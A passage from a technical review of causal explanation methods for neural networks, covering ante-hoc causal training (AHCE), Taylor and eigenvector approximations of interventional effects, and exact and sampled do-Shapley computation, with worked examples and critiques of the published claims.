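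These experiments used images and did not include CREDO. In tabular data, a penalty can target exactly one column, which may make it more effective than a mask over pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues also allow that attribution penalties can work when the desired explanation has a sound causal basis. But their results show why a network whose explanations agree with a prior still needs a separate test of its behavior. In one setting with a strong patch cue, combining all their training objectives improved accuracy, increased reliance on the garment and made the explanations look better. Yet the explanations became less faithful to the network, probably because they shifted toward the garment more than its behavior did.

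## 2023 to 2024: a network with causal links between its inputs

Pushing a network toward a stated total effect with CREDO requires information about how the mediators respond, which Kancheti and colleagues took from regressions fitted outside the network. In *Learning Causal Attributions in Neural Networks*, posted in March 2023, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues moved these equations into the network and trained them together with the rest of it. Reddy and colleagues published a revised version at AAAI in 2024 as *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*.

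The method is called Ante-Hoc Causal Explanations (AHCE). "Ante-hoc" means the explanation is part of the network's design and training, whereas a post-hoc method starts from a finished network. Reddy and colleagues name Vig and coauthors' 2020 study of gender bias in language models as the closest earlier work. It also measured direct and indirect effects, but in finished models.

### Layer 0

AHCE adds connections between inputs, which an ordinary network lacks. The analyst supplies a causal graph of the inputs, and the network gets a trainable link for every arrow in the graph. These links form a new layer, layer 0, in front of the ordinary layers. Layer 0 predicts each input from its direct causes.

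For the income network with status $S$, education $E$ and job role $R$, the whole calculation is

$$\hat{E} = g(S),\quad \hat{R} = h(S, \hat{E}),\quad \hat{y} = f(S, \hat{E}, \hat{R}).$$

Status has no causes in the graph, so layer 0 passes it on unchanged. The function $f$ stands for the ordinary network with its hidden layers substituted out, as in 2019. For $g$ and $h$, Reddy and colleagues used linear regressions on synthetic data and small multilayer networks on real data. They also allow an incomplete graph, but layer 0 then captures only the effects that run along the links in that graph.

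The equations for $\hat{E}$ and $\hat{R}$ have the form of an SCM without its noise terms, so layer 0 generates the same amount of education for everyone of a given status, although real people of the same status differ. Several of the method's weaknesses come from this simplification.

### Two phases in each epoch

An epoch is normally one pass through the training data. AHCE splits each epoch into two phases:

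1. Training freezes layer 0 and adjusts the other layers on the recorded values of all inputs. This is ordinary training.
2. Training takes from the data only the inputs that have no causes in the graph. Layer 0 generates all the others, and training then adjusts every layer, including layer 0.

The phases alternate until the loss is low enough. In outline, the published loss for one example in phase 2 is

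$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred}\big(f(\hat{x}), y\big) + \mathcal{L}_{rec}(\hat{x}, x),$$

where $x$ contains the recorded inputs and $\hat{x}$ the generated ones. The prediction term compares the network's output with the recorded outcome $y$. The reconstruction term measures how far the generated inputs are from the recorded ones. It has no effect in phase 1, because layer 0 is frozen there.

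The training algorithm in the March 2023 version mentions only the prediction of $y$. Without a reconstruction term, layer 0 can generate any education value that leads to the right income. For example, if the network gives education half its proper weight, doubling the generated value corrects the prediction. If the network ignores education, the outcome contains no information about what layer 0 should generate.

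### The training algorithm on a linear example

Suppose past incomes followed $I = 3S + E$ with $E = 2S + U$, where $S$ and $U$ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The network computes $f(s, e) = as + be$, and layer 0 generates education as $\hat{e} = cs$. The correct weights are $a = 3$, $b = 1$ and $c = 2$.

With squared errors, the average loss in phase 1 is

$$(5 - a - 2b)^2 + (1 - b)^2,$$

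which is zero only at $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. In phase 2 the network's prediction is $(a + bc)s$, while the recorded income is $5S + U$. If both terms of the loss have the same weight, the average loss is

$$\big[(5 - a - bc)^2 + 1\big] + \big[(2 - c)^2 + 1\big].$$

The two ones come from $U$, which layer 0 cannot generate. Let layer 0 start at $c = 0$. To keep the arithmetic short, let phase 1 run until its loss is zero, and let phase 2 take a single gradient step with a step size of 0.1. The weights then develop as follows:

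| Epoch | $a$, $b$, $c$ after phase 1 | $a$, $b$, $c$ after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 3.40, 1.00, 0.80 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 0.80 | 3.24, 1.19, 1.28 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 1.28 | 3.14, 1.18, 1.57 |
| Limit | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |

At the start of phase 2 in the first epoch, everyone's generated education is zero, so the network predicts an income of 3 for a status of 1, where the average is 5. The gradient step corrects this partly by raising $c$ and partly by raising the direct weight of status to 3.4. The increase in the direct weight is a mistake that contradicts the recorded data, so phase 1 of the next epoch reverses it. The error in $c$ shrinks by 40% per epoch. In this example, both phases lead to the same final weights, so training reaches the correct solution.

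### Computing direct and indirect effects

Pearl's definitions require the network's output for a person with one status and the education they would have had with another status. A network with layer 0 can compute this output because it uses status twice, once as a direct input to $f$ and once as an input to layer 0, which generates education. The algorithm of Reddy and colleagues uses a different value of status for each input.

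For a move of status from 0 to 1 in the trained linear network, three runs are enough:

| Run | Status read by $f$ | Status read by layer 0 | Generated education | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For the direct effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| For the indirect effect | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Subtracting the baseline output gives a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of 2. Education has no mediators, so raising it by one unit has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 0. These effects are correct for the equations that generated the data.

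The published version organizes the general calculation into steps S1 to S4. Apart from the input under study and its mediators, all inputs start at their averages in the training data. The input under study takes its new value or its baseline value, depending on the run, and layer 0 supplies the averages of the mediators. If a mediator $x_p$ has other causes besides $x_i$, the calculation averages over them:

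$$\mathbb{E}[x_p \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] = \mathbb{E}_{pa}\big[\mathbb{E}[x_p \mid x_i = \alpha,\, pa]\big],$$

where $pa$ stands for those other causes. The procedure then applies the Taylor estimate of 2019 to these averages, with covariances that also reflect the intervention, and subtracts the baseline. Repeating it for many values of $\alpha$ gives a curve. In their experiments, Reddy and colleagues used 1,000 values for each continuous input.

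An appendix to the March 2023 version uses the baseline of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, which averages the output over all possible interventions. That average is enough to define a total effect. But for direct and indirect effects, layer 0 has to generate education from an actual baseline status. An average output does not provide one, so an analyst has to choose a reference value, such as the average status.

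### Latent confounders and the identifiability claim

Reddy and colleagues assume that the causal graph has no latent confounders, because layer 0 must predict how the mediators respond to an intervention. It can't learn this from observational data if a hidden variable influences both an input and its mediator. They call the assumption "fairly general" because the method still allows common causes that are in the data, since the graph includes them.

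An unrecorded common cause of the inputs can matter a great deal, though. Suppose the neighborhood a person grew up in affects both status and education, but nobody recorded it. Let $S = H + V$, where $H$ is the neighborhood and both terms have a variance of one half, and let $E = 2S + H + U$. An intervention that raises someone's status by 1 raises their education by 2. But people whose status is higher by 1 also tend to come from better neighborhoods, so their education is higher by 2.5 on average. Layer 0 would learn 2.5, and if the network's weight on education is 1, the indirect effect of status would appear to be 2.5 instead of 2.

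A hidden common cause of education and income may change the network's weight on education, but it does not produce this error, because the calculation is still correct for a network with that weight. The effect of education on the network's output then differs from its effect on real income.

Reddy and colleagues also claim that the indirect effect of an input $x_i$ in a network is identifiable if and only if two conditions hold. "Identifiable" usually means that the available data and assumptions determine the effect's value. The first condition is that the network has links from $x_i$ to its children, the inputs it directly influences, and that these links reflect the real causal relationships. The second is that the network learns the weights of these links along with its other weights. They presented this claim as a proposition with a proof in the March 2023 version, but as a hypothesis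 in the published version.

The proof starts with an ordinary network, where inputs have no indirect effects on the output. When links are added between the inputs, an intervention on $x_i$ changes the inputs downstream of it, and these in turn change the output. Measuring that change requires the weights of the links, so, according to the proof, the network has to learn them while it learns to predict.

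Reddy and colleagues also prove that direct and indirect effects in the linked network are "experimentally identifiable", meaning that experiments which set $x_i$ and its mediators would determine them. They do this by checking that the remaining inputs block the relevant backdoor paths. Such experiments would be difficult on people, but on a network they only require running the function on chosen inputs.

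The design also has limitations that follow from its equations.

### Totals under interaction

The published paper calculates the total effect by adding the direct and indirect effects, which gives the wrong result when an input interacts with its mediators. In the earlier example, $f(s, e) = 3s + e + se$, the sum is 5, but the total effect is 7.

The linked network could compute the right total without new training. If both $f$ and layer 0 receive the new status, the network generates an education of 2 and outputs $3 + 2 + 2 = 7$. The algorithm in the March 2023 version is titled as a calculation of this quantity, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)]$, but none of its three cases uses the new value in both places.

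This limitation concerns only how one adds up the effects. Each of the two numbers can still be correct by Pearl's definitions.

### What phase 2 leaves undetermined

In phase 2 a mediator is an exact function of its causes. If layer 0 generates $\hat{e} = 2s$, the linear network computes

$$as + b(2s) = (a + 2b)s,$$

so the prediction loss depends only on $a + 2b$. Any network in which this sum is 5 fits equally well:

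| $a$ | $b$ | Direct effect of status | Indirect effect of status | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The reconstruction term cannot distinguish between these networks either, because it depends only on layer 0. Only phase 1 can therefore separate the direct effect from the indirect one. It uses recorded education, which varies among people of the same status.

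How well phase 1 does this depends on how much $U$ varies. If $a + 2b = 5$, the phase 1 loss is $(1 - b)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(U)$. A network that ignores education ($b = 0$) has a loss of 1 if $U$ has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.01 if the standard deviation is 0.1. Income has a variance of about 25, so training could easily stop before correcting such a small error.

Reddy and colleagues used similar data in their tests. In one of their synthetic datasets from March 2023, a variable $W$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and its mediator is $Z = 2W + \mathcal{N}(0, 0.1)$. $W$ accounts for 97% of the variance of $Z$ if 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise, or 77% if it is the variance. In the first case, a network can learn little from the data about how much of $W$'s effect passes through $Z$.

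The direct effect has a related problem. Calculating it requires the network's output for a new status combined with the education typical of the old one. Phase 2 never generates this combination, and phase 1 includes it only if it occurs in the data. When $U$ varies little, neither phase trains the network on the inputs needed to calculate the direct effect, so layer 0 does not solve the earlier problem of unrealistic combinations.

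### Conflicts between the phases

In the linear example both phases lead to the same weights, but a curved relationship can make them disagree. Suppose that income is $E^2$ and that $E = 2S + U$ as before. Phase 1 trains the network to compute $e^2$. In phase 2, the average income of people with status $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(2s + U)^2] = 4s^2 + 1,$$

whereas squaring the generated education gives only $4s^2$. The missing 1 is the variance of $U$.

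Training can reduce this error by changing the network. If layer 0 stays at $2s$ and the network has the form $e^2 + k$, the prediction loss is lowest at $k = 0$ in phase 1 and at $k = 1$ in phase 2. With equal weights on the two losses, their sum is lowest at $k = 0.5$, which makes the prediction for every complete record too high by 0.5. This constant cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the effects stay correct here, but with other functions the distortion may not cancel.

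Training can also change layer 0. An education of $\sqrt{4s^2 + 1}$ would give the right average income, but it would be 1 for people of average status, whose average education is zero. The prediction term rewards this error and the reconstruction term penalizes it, so the result depends on the balance between them.

The lack of noise can also affect the calculation of effects after training. Consider a network that computes $se^2$. Under $do(S = 1)$, education is $2 + U$ and the average output is 5, while the generated education of 2 gives an output of 4. The second-order term in the Taylor estimate could add the missing 1, but only if it uses education's variance under the intervention. Reddy and colleagues say they calculate covariances after evaluating the features under the intervention. If they take the feature values from layer 0 alone, education has no variance and the estimate stays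 at 4.

### Chains of mediators

In the main text of the published version, only an input's children count as its mediators. Steps S2 and S3 update these children and keep later descendants at their averages. In a chain from A to B to C, the calculation therefore leaves out the part of A's effect that passes through both B and C.

For example, let status influence education and education influence job role, with $E = 2S$ and $R = 3E$. Status has no direct influence on job role here, and the network computes $f(s, e, r) = s + e + r$. When status rises from 0 to 1, education rises to 2 and job role to 6:

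| | Education | Job role | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the children respond | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| All descendants respond | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The direct effect is 1 either way, because education and job role should both stay at their baseline values, which are their averages in this example.

Defining mediators as children is reasonable, because all of the influence of status on job role passes through education, and holding education fixed blocks it. The error arises because the steps do not update job role after education changes. If status also had a direct link to job role, job role would count as a child and the steps would update it, but the result would be correct only if that update used the new value of education.

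Other parts of the work describe the calculation correctly. The March 2023 version defines mediators as all descendants on a path to the output and updates them in topological order, causes before effects. The proof in the published version's appendix also includes every input on such a path. Software using this wider definition would return 8 in the example. Phase 2 of training also avoids the problem, since it generates every input that has a cause in the graph. The omission is therefore easy to correct, but someone who implemented only the steps in the main text would underestimate or overestimate effects in any graph with longer chains.

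### Fitting the links after training

The hardest claim in the work to defend is that indirect effects require links learned together with the network. In the linear example, an analyst could train an ordinary network on the recorded data, which gives $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, and then separately regress education on status, which gives $c = 2$. With these weights, the same three runs give a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of 2, as they do with AHCE.

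Other methods already work this way. Heskes and colleagues split causal Shapley values into direct and indirect parts for models they had already trained. Saha and colleagues fit a generative model of the inputs for a trained network and describe their framework as post-hoc. The contributions it computes differ from indirect effects, but it also learns the relations between inputs separately from the network.

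Pearl's identity leads to the same conclusion. In the abstract of the published version, Reddy and colleagues write that previous approaches considered "only direct and total causal effects". A method that correctly provides both for moves in either direction also determines the indirect effect:

$$IE(x, x^*) = DE(x^*, x) - TE(x^*, x).$$

In the network with an interaction, moving status from 1 back to 0 has a direct effect of $-5$ and a total effect of $-7$. The direct effect exceeds the total effect by 2, which is the indirect effect of moving status from 0 to 1.

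The "only if" part of the claim therefore holds only under the convention that the network alone is the SCM. An ordinary network then has no equation for education, and its indirect effects are zero. Zero is a definite value, so even under this convention the indirect effect is identifiable in the usual sense, but it does not correspond to the indirect effect in the world.

The convention is also stricter than the one Reddy and colleagues use elsewhere. Their SCM of an ordinary network includes variables $U$ that make the inputs correlated, although they say that these variables are not part of the network. An SCM that may contain such outside variables could also contain outside equations that describe how the inputs influence one another.

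### The reasons for joint training

Reddy and colleagues want an explanation to describe the model itself. They warn that a method that relies on statistical relationships in the data may incorrectly explain a network that does not contain them. Janzing and colleagues made a similar argument and concluded that the other inputs should not respond at all. Reddy and colleagues accept the premise but change the network so that it contains the relationships.

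However, layer 0 takes no part in an ordinary prediction. When all of an applicant's data are on record, the network can compute its output from them as in phase 1, without generating anything. The trained links describe how the applicant's education would respond to a different status, not a calculation that led to the applicant's prediction. In that respect they resemble separately fitted equations.

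Reddy and colleagues also note a growing demand for models that are interpretable by design. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models instead of explanations added afterwards. AHCE only partly meets this demand. The links between inputs may be simple enough to inspect, especially if they are linear, but the function from inputs to output is still an ordinary network with hidden layers.

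Joint training could have a practical advantage when some inputs are missing. Phase 2 trains the network to predict the outcome from the root causes alone, which would help when a person's status is known but their education is still in the future. In the example with income equal to $E^2$, a separately fitted layer 0 would lead the network to predict $4s^2$, which is too low by 1 on average. The compromise network with $k = 0.5$ would halve that error, but its predictions would be worse for people whose education is on record.

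## Approximations for networks with many inputs

Averages over two or three inputs, as in the income examples, are easy to compute. But a network with $n$ inputs that can each take $k$ values has $k^n$ input combinations, or about 280 trillion for 48 yes-or-no inputs. Reddy and colleagues give the amount of computation as roughly $n^k$, which would be only 2,304 here, but they seem to have swapped the two letters.

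The plain average over the training examples avoids listing the combinations, but an analyst has to repeat it for every value of every input. With 48 inputs, 1,000 values for each and 3,360 training examples, this takes about 161 million runs of the network. Researchers have therefore looked for faster approximations, first for average causal effects and then for causal Shapley values.

### Curvature along eigenvectors

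The Taylor estimate of 2019 is the network's output at the average input plus a correction, which is half the sum of all second derivatives, each multiplied by a covariance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that computing the second derivatives takes about one backward pass per input, compared with one forward pass per training example for the plain average. This is still slow for images. Each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so there are over 600,000 second derivatives, which the formula multiplies by their covariances and adds into a single number.

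Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a way to get that number without the individual derivatives. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are directions in which the inputs vary without being correlated with one another. Let $v_r$ be an eigenvector multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, which is the standard deviation in that direction. The covariance matrix is then the sum of the products $v_r v_r^T$, and the sum in the Taylor formula becomes

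$$\sum_{j,l} \frac{\partial^2 f(\mu)}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_l}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_l) = \sum_r v_r^T\, \nabla^2 f(\mu)\, v_r.$$

Each term on the right is the network's curvature in one direction. Three values of the function are enough to estimate it, one at the average input and one a small step $\epsilon$ to either side:

$$v_r^T\, \nabla^2 f(\mu)\, v_r \approx \frac{f(\mu + \epsilon v_r) + f(\mu - \epsilon v_r) - 2f(\mu)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

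This gives the same answer for the earlier function $f(a, b, c) = abc$. Set $a$ to $\alpha$, and let $b$ and $c$ have variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. The two scaled eigenvectors are about $(0.87, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$. The curvature is $1.5\alpha$ along the first and $-0.5\alpha$ along the second. Half their sum is $0.5\alpha$, which equals $\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(b, c)$, as before.

On a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, the shortcut took 0.04 seconds per computation, while the exact calculation took 3.04 seconds. At that rate, computing one effect for each of the 784 pixels would take about half a minute instead of 40 minutes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues plotted the approximate correction against the exact one for different interventions, and the two agreed almost perfectly.

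Their step size is $10^{-6}$, and the formula divides by its square, $10^{-12}$, which magnifies rounding errors. Neural network software usually stores numbers to about seven digits, so a rounding error of $10^{-7}$ in the output would become an error of 100,000 in the curvature. With 16 digits the error would be around 0.0001, so the close agreement suggests that they used the higher precision.

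For MNIST, the approximation by Chattopadhyay and colleagues takes 1,569 evaluations of the network. They describe this as three forward passes, two of which each process a batch with one input per eigenvector. Averaging the output over 400 randomly chosen images takes about a quarter as many evaluations. If the output is a probability, its standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the standard error of the average is at most 0.025. Sampling also requires no assumption about the shape of the function.

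### Quadratic functions and rectified linear units

The Taylor estimate is exact for quadratic functions, whose second derivatives are constant. If $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $x^2$ is 1, and so is the estimate. If $x$ is also normally distributed, the average of $x^4$ is 3, but the estimate is 0 because $x^4$ and its second derivative are both 0 at $x = 0$.

Rectified linear units cause a more common problem, because their second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink. Suppose that education is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1, and that a network computes $\max(0, s + e)$. The method sets status and leaves education at its usual distribution:

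| Status set to | Actual average output | Taylor estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.008 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.083 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.008 | 2 |

The estimate is the output for someone with average education. Raising status from −1 to 0 increases the average output by 0.32, because people with more education cross the threshold, but the estimate implies no effect.

The eigenvector shortcut cannot recover the missing correction, because both of its steps almost always stay on the same side of the kink. When the status is exactly 0, the steps fall on opposite sides, and the formula gives a curvature of one million. A larger step would avoid this extreme value but no longer measure the second derivative. If the smooth function $\log(1 + e^x)$ replaces the rectified unit, the estimate at a status of 0 is 0.82 and the actual average is 0.81.

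### Stored statistics for recurrent networks

For recurrent networks that feed their outputs back as inputs, the 2019 method has to simulate the intervention for every feature, time step and value before applying the Taylor formula.

Reddy and colleagues do this work in advance. For every training sequence, they simulate each intervention and store the resulting means and covariances. To explain a new sequence, they find the most similar training sequence, look up the stored intervention closest to the one they need, and use its means and covariances in the Taylor formula. They call this binning because one training sequence represents all the sequences near it.

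The error depends on how close the match is. In the income example, suppose the stored interventions set status to 0, 1 and 2. For a status of 1.4, the method would look up the entry for 1, where average education is 2 instead of 2.8. Storing more values would reduce this error but use more memory. With 48 features, one covariance matrix has 2,304 entries. Storing a matrix for every combination of 48 features, ten values and 3,360 sequences would take about 3.7 billion numbers, even without separate entries for each time step.

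To save memory, Reddy and colleagues group similar sequences and store statistics only for the center of each group. They tried two grouping methods. The first uses a KD tree, a data structure for finding nearby points, and treats two sequences as neighbors if they lie within a chosen distance. The second, DBSCAN, groups sequences in dense regions and leaves isolated ones ungrouped. It also requires a minimum number of neighbors, and setting this number too high leaves many sequences ungrouped.

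For the KD tree, a distance threshold of 10 worked best, and thresholds up to 20 were acceptable. The distance is Euclidean, so it depends on the units of measurement and the length of the sequence. If a parking brake is recorded as 0 or 1, two sequences that differ only in the brake at 50 time steps are about 7 apart. A threshold of 10 could therefore put a takeoff with the brake on in the same group as one with it off. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal distance would reflect the accuracy of the resulting effects.

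### Replacing the second derivatives with gradients

Reddy and colleagues also save time by replacing the matrix of second derivatives with $J^T J$, where $J$ contains the first derivatives of the network. For a single output, this is the outer product of the gradient with itself, so it requires only one backward pass. They call it a Gauss-Newton approximation, but that method approximates the second derivatives of a squared-error loss, not those of the network's output.

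The Gauss-Newton method minimizes squared errors. It normally takes derivatives with respect to the weights, but the algebra is the same for inputs. For the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(f(x) - y)^2$, the second derivatives are

$$\nabla^2 L = \nabla f\,\nabla f^T + (f(x) - y)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

If the prediction is nearly correct, $f(x) - y$ is small, so the method keeps only the first term. The dropped term contains $\nabla^2 f$, which the Taylor estimate requires. Replacing $\nabla^2 f$ with $J^T J$ is therefore unjustified, however accurate the network is.

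A linear function shows the error. Let $f(x) = 2x$, where $x$ has a variance of 1. The second derivative is zero, so the correct adjustment is zero. But the squared gradient is 4, and the approximation adds half of that to the average output. In general it adds half of $\nabla f^T C\,\nabla f$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix. This quantity is never negative, even when the correct adjustment is, and multiplying the output by 10 makes it 100 times larger.

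For a linear function, the error is the same under every intervention on another input, so subtracting a baseline removes it, but this fails when the inputs interact. In the income network $f(s, e) = 3s + e + se$, if $S$ and $U$ each have a variance of 1, education has a variance of 5. Once status is set, the function is linear in education, so the correct adjustment is zero. The approximation adds 2.5 at a status of 0 and 10 at a status of 1, so the effect of status with education at its usual distribution appears to be 10.5 instead of 3.

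The error is limited when outputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a sigmoid turns a sum with a variance of 1 into a probability, and the probability at the average input is 0.9. The correct correction is about −0.036, and the approximation gives about 0.004. This has the wrong sign, but the result is close to the one without any correction.

### Timings on flight simulator data

Reddy and colleagues timed these methods on data from an industrial flight simulator. In the first dataset, the parking brake was applied during takeoff. It has 48 features and 3,360 sequences. The second, with 96 features and 6,370 sequences, covers takeoffs with the wrong flap, and the third, with 52 features and 4,403 sequences, covers several brake faults. In each case a recurrent network learned to recognize abnormal sequences. The times are in minutes:

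| Method | Parking brake | Wrong flap | Brake faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| All second derivatives | 64.50 | 69.33 | 176 |
| Eigenvector shortcut | 20 | 41 | 91 |
| $J^T J$ | 18.5 | 24 | 48.50 |
| Stored statistics, all second derivatives | 21.50 | 25.5 | 73 |
| Stored statistics, eigenvector shortcut | 0.13 | 20 | 25 |
| Stored statistics, $J^T J$ | 0.004 | 1 | 3 |

Reddy and colleagues write that binning made the calculation 3 to 10 times faster, but the table shows a different range. With all second derivatives, binning made it 2.4 to 3 times faster. With the eigenvector shortcut, binning made it twice as fast on the flap data and about 150 times faster on the parking brake data, a difference they do not explain. The fastest time, 0.004 minutes (about a quarter of a second), almost certainly excludes the preparatory phase, which has to simulate interventions on thousands of sequences.

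The loss of accuracy is harder to judge, because Reddy and colleagues show it only in plots of the absolute effect of each feature at each time step. These plots can't show whether an approximation changes the sign of an effect. They say the approximations are close to the exact results in many cases, but give no error figures. The fastest method in the table relies on $J^T J$, so its speed is not a good reason to use it without a numerical check.

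Reddy and colleagues used the flight data only to test the faster calculation of average effects, so they also did not test AHCE's links between inputs on these networks. They used the two-phase training and the calculation of direct and indirect effects only on datasets with at most 11 features.

### One causal model for all Shapley values

Computing causal Shapley values requires the expected output under an intervention on each subset of the inputs. A network with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ subsets, which is about a million for 20 inputs and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Estimating the expected output for even one subset can take considerable work if the analyst has only observational data.

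In 2022, Jung and several coauthors proposed do-SHAP, a general method for these values. According to *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, it treats each set separately. The analyst derives a formula for the intervention's effect in terms of observational data, then trains models to estimate its parts. In the income example, setting education requires averaging over status, while setting job role requires averaging over status and education. Jung and coauthors wrote that they knew of no general estimator for the expression they needed.

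In 2025, Parafita and colleagues replaced the separate estimators with one learned SCM. The analyst supplies a causal graph, and a generative model with that graph learns to reproduce the data. To evaluate any set of inputs, the model fixes their values, generates the remaining variables in causal order, and averages the output over many samples. To explain a trained predictor, the method uses the predictor as the SCM's last equation.

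The learned equations need not match the real ones. If the graph and the observed distribution determine the effect of an intervention, every SCM that has this graph and reproduces this distribution gives the same effect. This can hold even with some latent confounders. The learned distribution is only approximate, however, and errors in modeling one variable can carry over to the variables it influences.

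Parafita and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known equations, repeating the experiment 30 times. They compared four kinds of SCM, from a linear one to models based on normalizing flows. The models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate Shapley values, and the linear model did poorly. Marginal Shapley values clearly differed from the correct causal ones. Training took at most about half an hour, even for the most complex graphs in the study.

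### Sets of inputs with the same effect

The causal graph can also make many of the $2^n$ evaluations unnecessary. In the earlier network that returns only education, setting status has no effect once education is fixed, so $\{E\}$ and $\{S, E\}$ have the same value. More generally, adding an input to a set does not change the set's value if every directed path from that input to the output passes through the set.

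Parafita and colleagues use this rule to reduce each set to its smallest equivalent. Their algorithm goes through the set's members in reverse causal order and removes those whose paths to the output are all blocked. It then stores the value of the reduced set and reuses it for other sets that reduce to the same one.

The algorithm was tested on random graphs with 5 to 20 features. In the larger graphs, the share of sets that still needed evaluation was close to the probability of an arrow between any two variables. An arrow probability of 10% left about 10% of the sets, which is a large reduction but still means evaluating about 105,000 of the $2^{20}$ sets for 20 features. With a linear SCM and an arrow probability of 25%, the algorithm was about ten times faster than evaluating every sampled set and twice as fast as storing results without reducing the sets.

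One experiment used 1,000 random orders to explain a single example with 100 features. Training the SCM took 16 seconds. Computing the Shapley values took 26 minutes and 1 second without storage, 25 minutes and 20 seconds with ordinary storage, and 21 minutes and 14 seconds with reduced sets. Ordinary storage saved little time because, with so many features, the same set rarely comes up twice.

The average error in this run was $2.71 \times 10^{-4}$, which is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the scores. If the features shared a change of 1 in the output, their average score would be 0.01, and an error of 0.00027 would be small by comparison. But Parafita and colleagues used squared errors in their accuracy test. If this figure is also a mean squared error, the typical error is about 0.016, which is larger than the average score.

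### Exact values from equivalent sets

In February 2026, Witter, Parafita and five coauthors showed how to find all the groups of equivalent sets directly. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* describes each group by its smallest and largest member. Every set between the two has the same value. If $v(c)$ is the value of group $c$, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_c w_i(c)\,v(c).$$

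The weight $w_i(c)$ combines the usual Shapley weights of all the sets in the group. It is positive if $i$ belongs to the smallest set and negative if $i$ is missing from the largest. If $i$ is in the largest set but not the smallest, the group contains matching sets with and without $i$, and their contributions cancel.

The network that returns only education has three groups: the empty set alone, $\{S\}$ alone, and $\{E\}$ together with $\{S, E\}$. For the person with status 1 and education 2, the groups' values are 0, 2 and 2. The weights for status are $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and 0, which give a score of 1. The weights for education are $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and 1, which also give a score of 1. These scores are the causal Shapley values found earlier.

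The algorithm starts from the set of all inputs and finds the smallest set equivalent to it. Removing any one member of this smaller set from the full set gives the largest set in another group of equivalent sets. Repeating this step finds every group without going through all $2^n$ sets. In the example, the search goes from $\{S, E\}$ to $\{S\}$ and then to the empty set. The running time is proportional to the number of groups multiplied by the time it takes to search the graph and evaluate one set.

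How much this saves depends on the graph. In the earlier chain of ten schooling stages, only the latest stage in a set matters, so the 1,024 sets form 11 groups. At the other extreme, every set is its own group.

The number of groups is not known in advance and may be too large to evaluate them all. For such cases, Witter and colleagues provide a sampler that explores groups next to those it has already found, giving priority to groups with large weights. Each evaluation adds a new group instead of repeating an old one. Existing Shapley estimators approximate the scores from these evaluations, and once the sampler has found all the groups, the calculation is exact up to rounding.

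Witter and colleagues tested these methods on 156 real datasets. The number of groups was often well below $2^n$, and the new sampler gave smaller errors than the same estimators with ordinary sampling. Its advantage grew as the number of evaluations approached the number of groups. Ordinary sampling was still inexact after twice as many evaluations as there were groups.

The reference values in these tests came from causal graphs and equations learned from the data. The errors therefore measure how well an estimator reproduces the Shapley values of a given SCM, not how accurately that SCM describes the real world. The researchers also tested only datasets small enough to evaluate every set of features after removing those with no directed path to the outcome.

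### Networks that use every input

Equivalent sets save little computation for an ordinary neural network. The output depends directly on every input, so each input has a direct arrow to the output that no other input can block. In the network $f(s, e) = 3s + e + se$, setting education does not make status irrelevant, so all four sets have to be evaluated. With 20 inputs, none of the roughly one million sets is redundant.

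Parafita and colleagues acknowledge this limit and excluded such graphs from their speed tests. They argue that a predictor should not use every available variable anyway. If status affects income only through education and job role, for example, a network that takes both as inputs doesn't need status. This can help when designing a new network, but it does not speed up explaining an existing one that uses status. The learned SCM is still useful there, because it can evaluate any set without a new estimator.

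### Checking whether the data determine the answer

No algorithm can compute a causal Shapley value from observational data if latent confounders leave the effect of an intervention undetermined. Witter and colleagues give an example in which $X$ takes the value of an unobserved variable $U$ with mean zero. In one model, $Y = X - U$ plus noise, and in another, $Y$ is only noise. Both models produce the same observational data because $X - U$ is always zero. But setting $X$ to 2 raises the average of $Y$ to 2 in the first model and leaves it at zero in the second.

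Parafita and colleagues checked each set for this problem only when the calculation reached it, so a failed check could waste a long calculation. Witter and colleagues prove that if the graph and the data determine the effect of setting each input alone, they also determine the effect of setting any combination. For 100 inputs, 100 checks before the calculation starts are therefore enough.

Total effects also require interventions only on single inputs. Computing them for 100 inputs, relative to the average prediction, takes 101 averages, one for each intervention and one with no intervention. The 100-feature test evaluated about 100,000 sets in 26 minutes, or one every 0.016 seconds. At that speed, all 100 total effects would take less than two seconds.

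## 2026: integrated gradients that follow a causal graph

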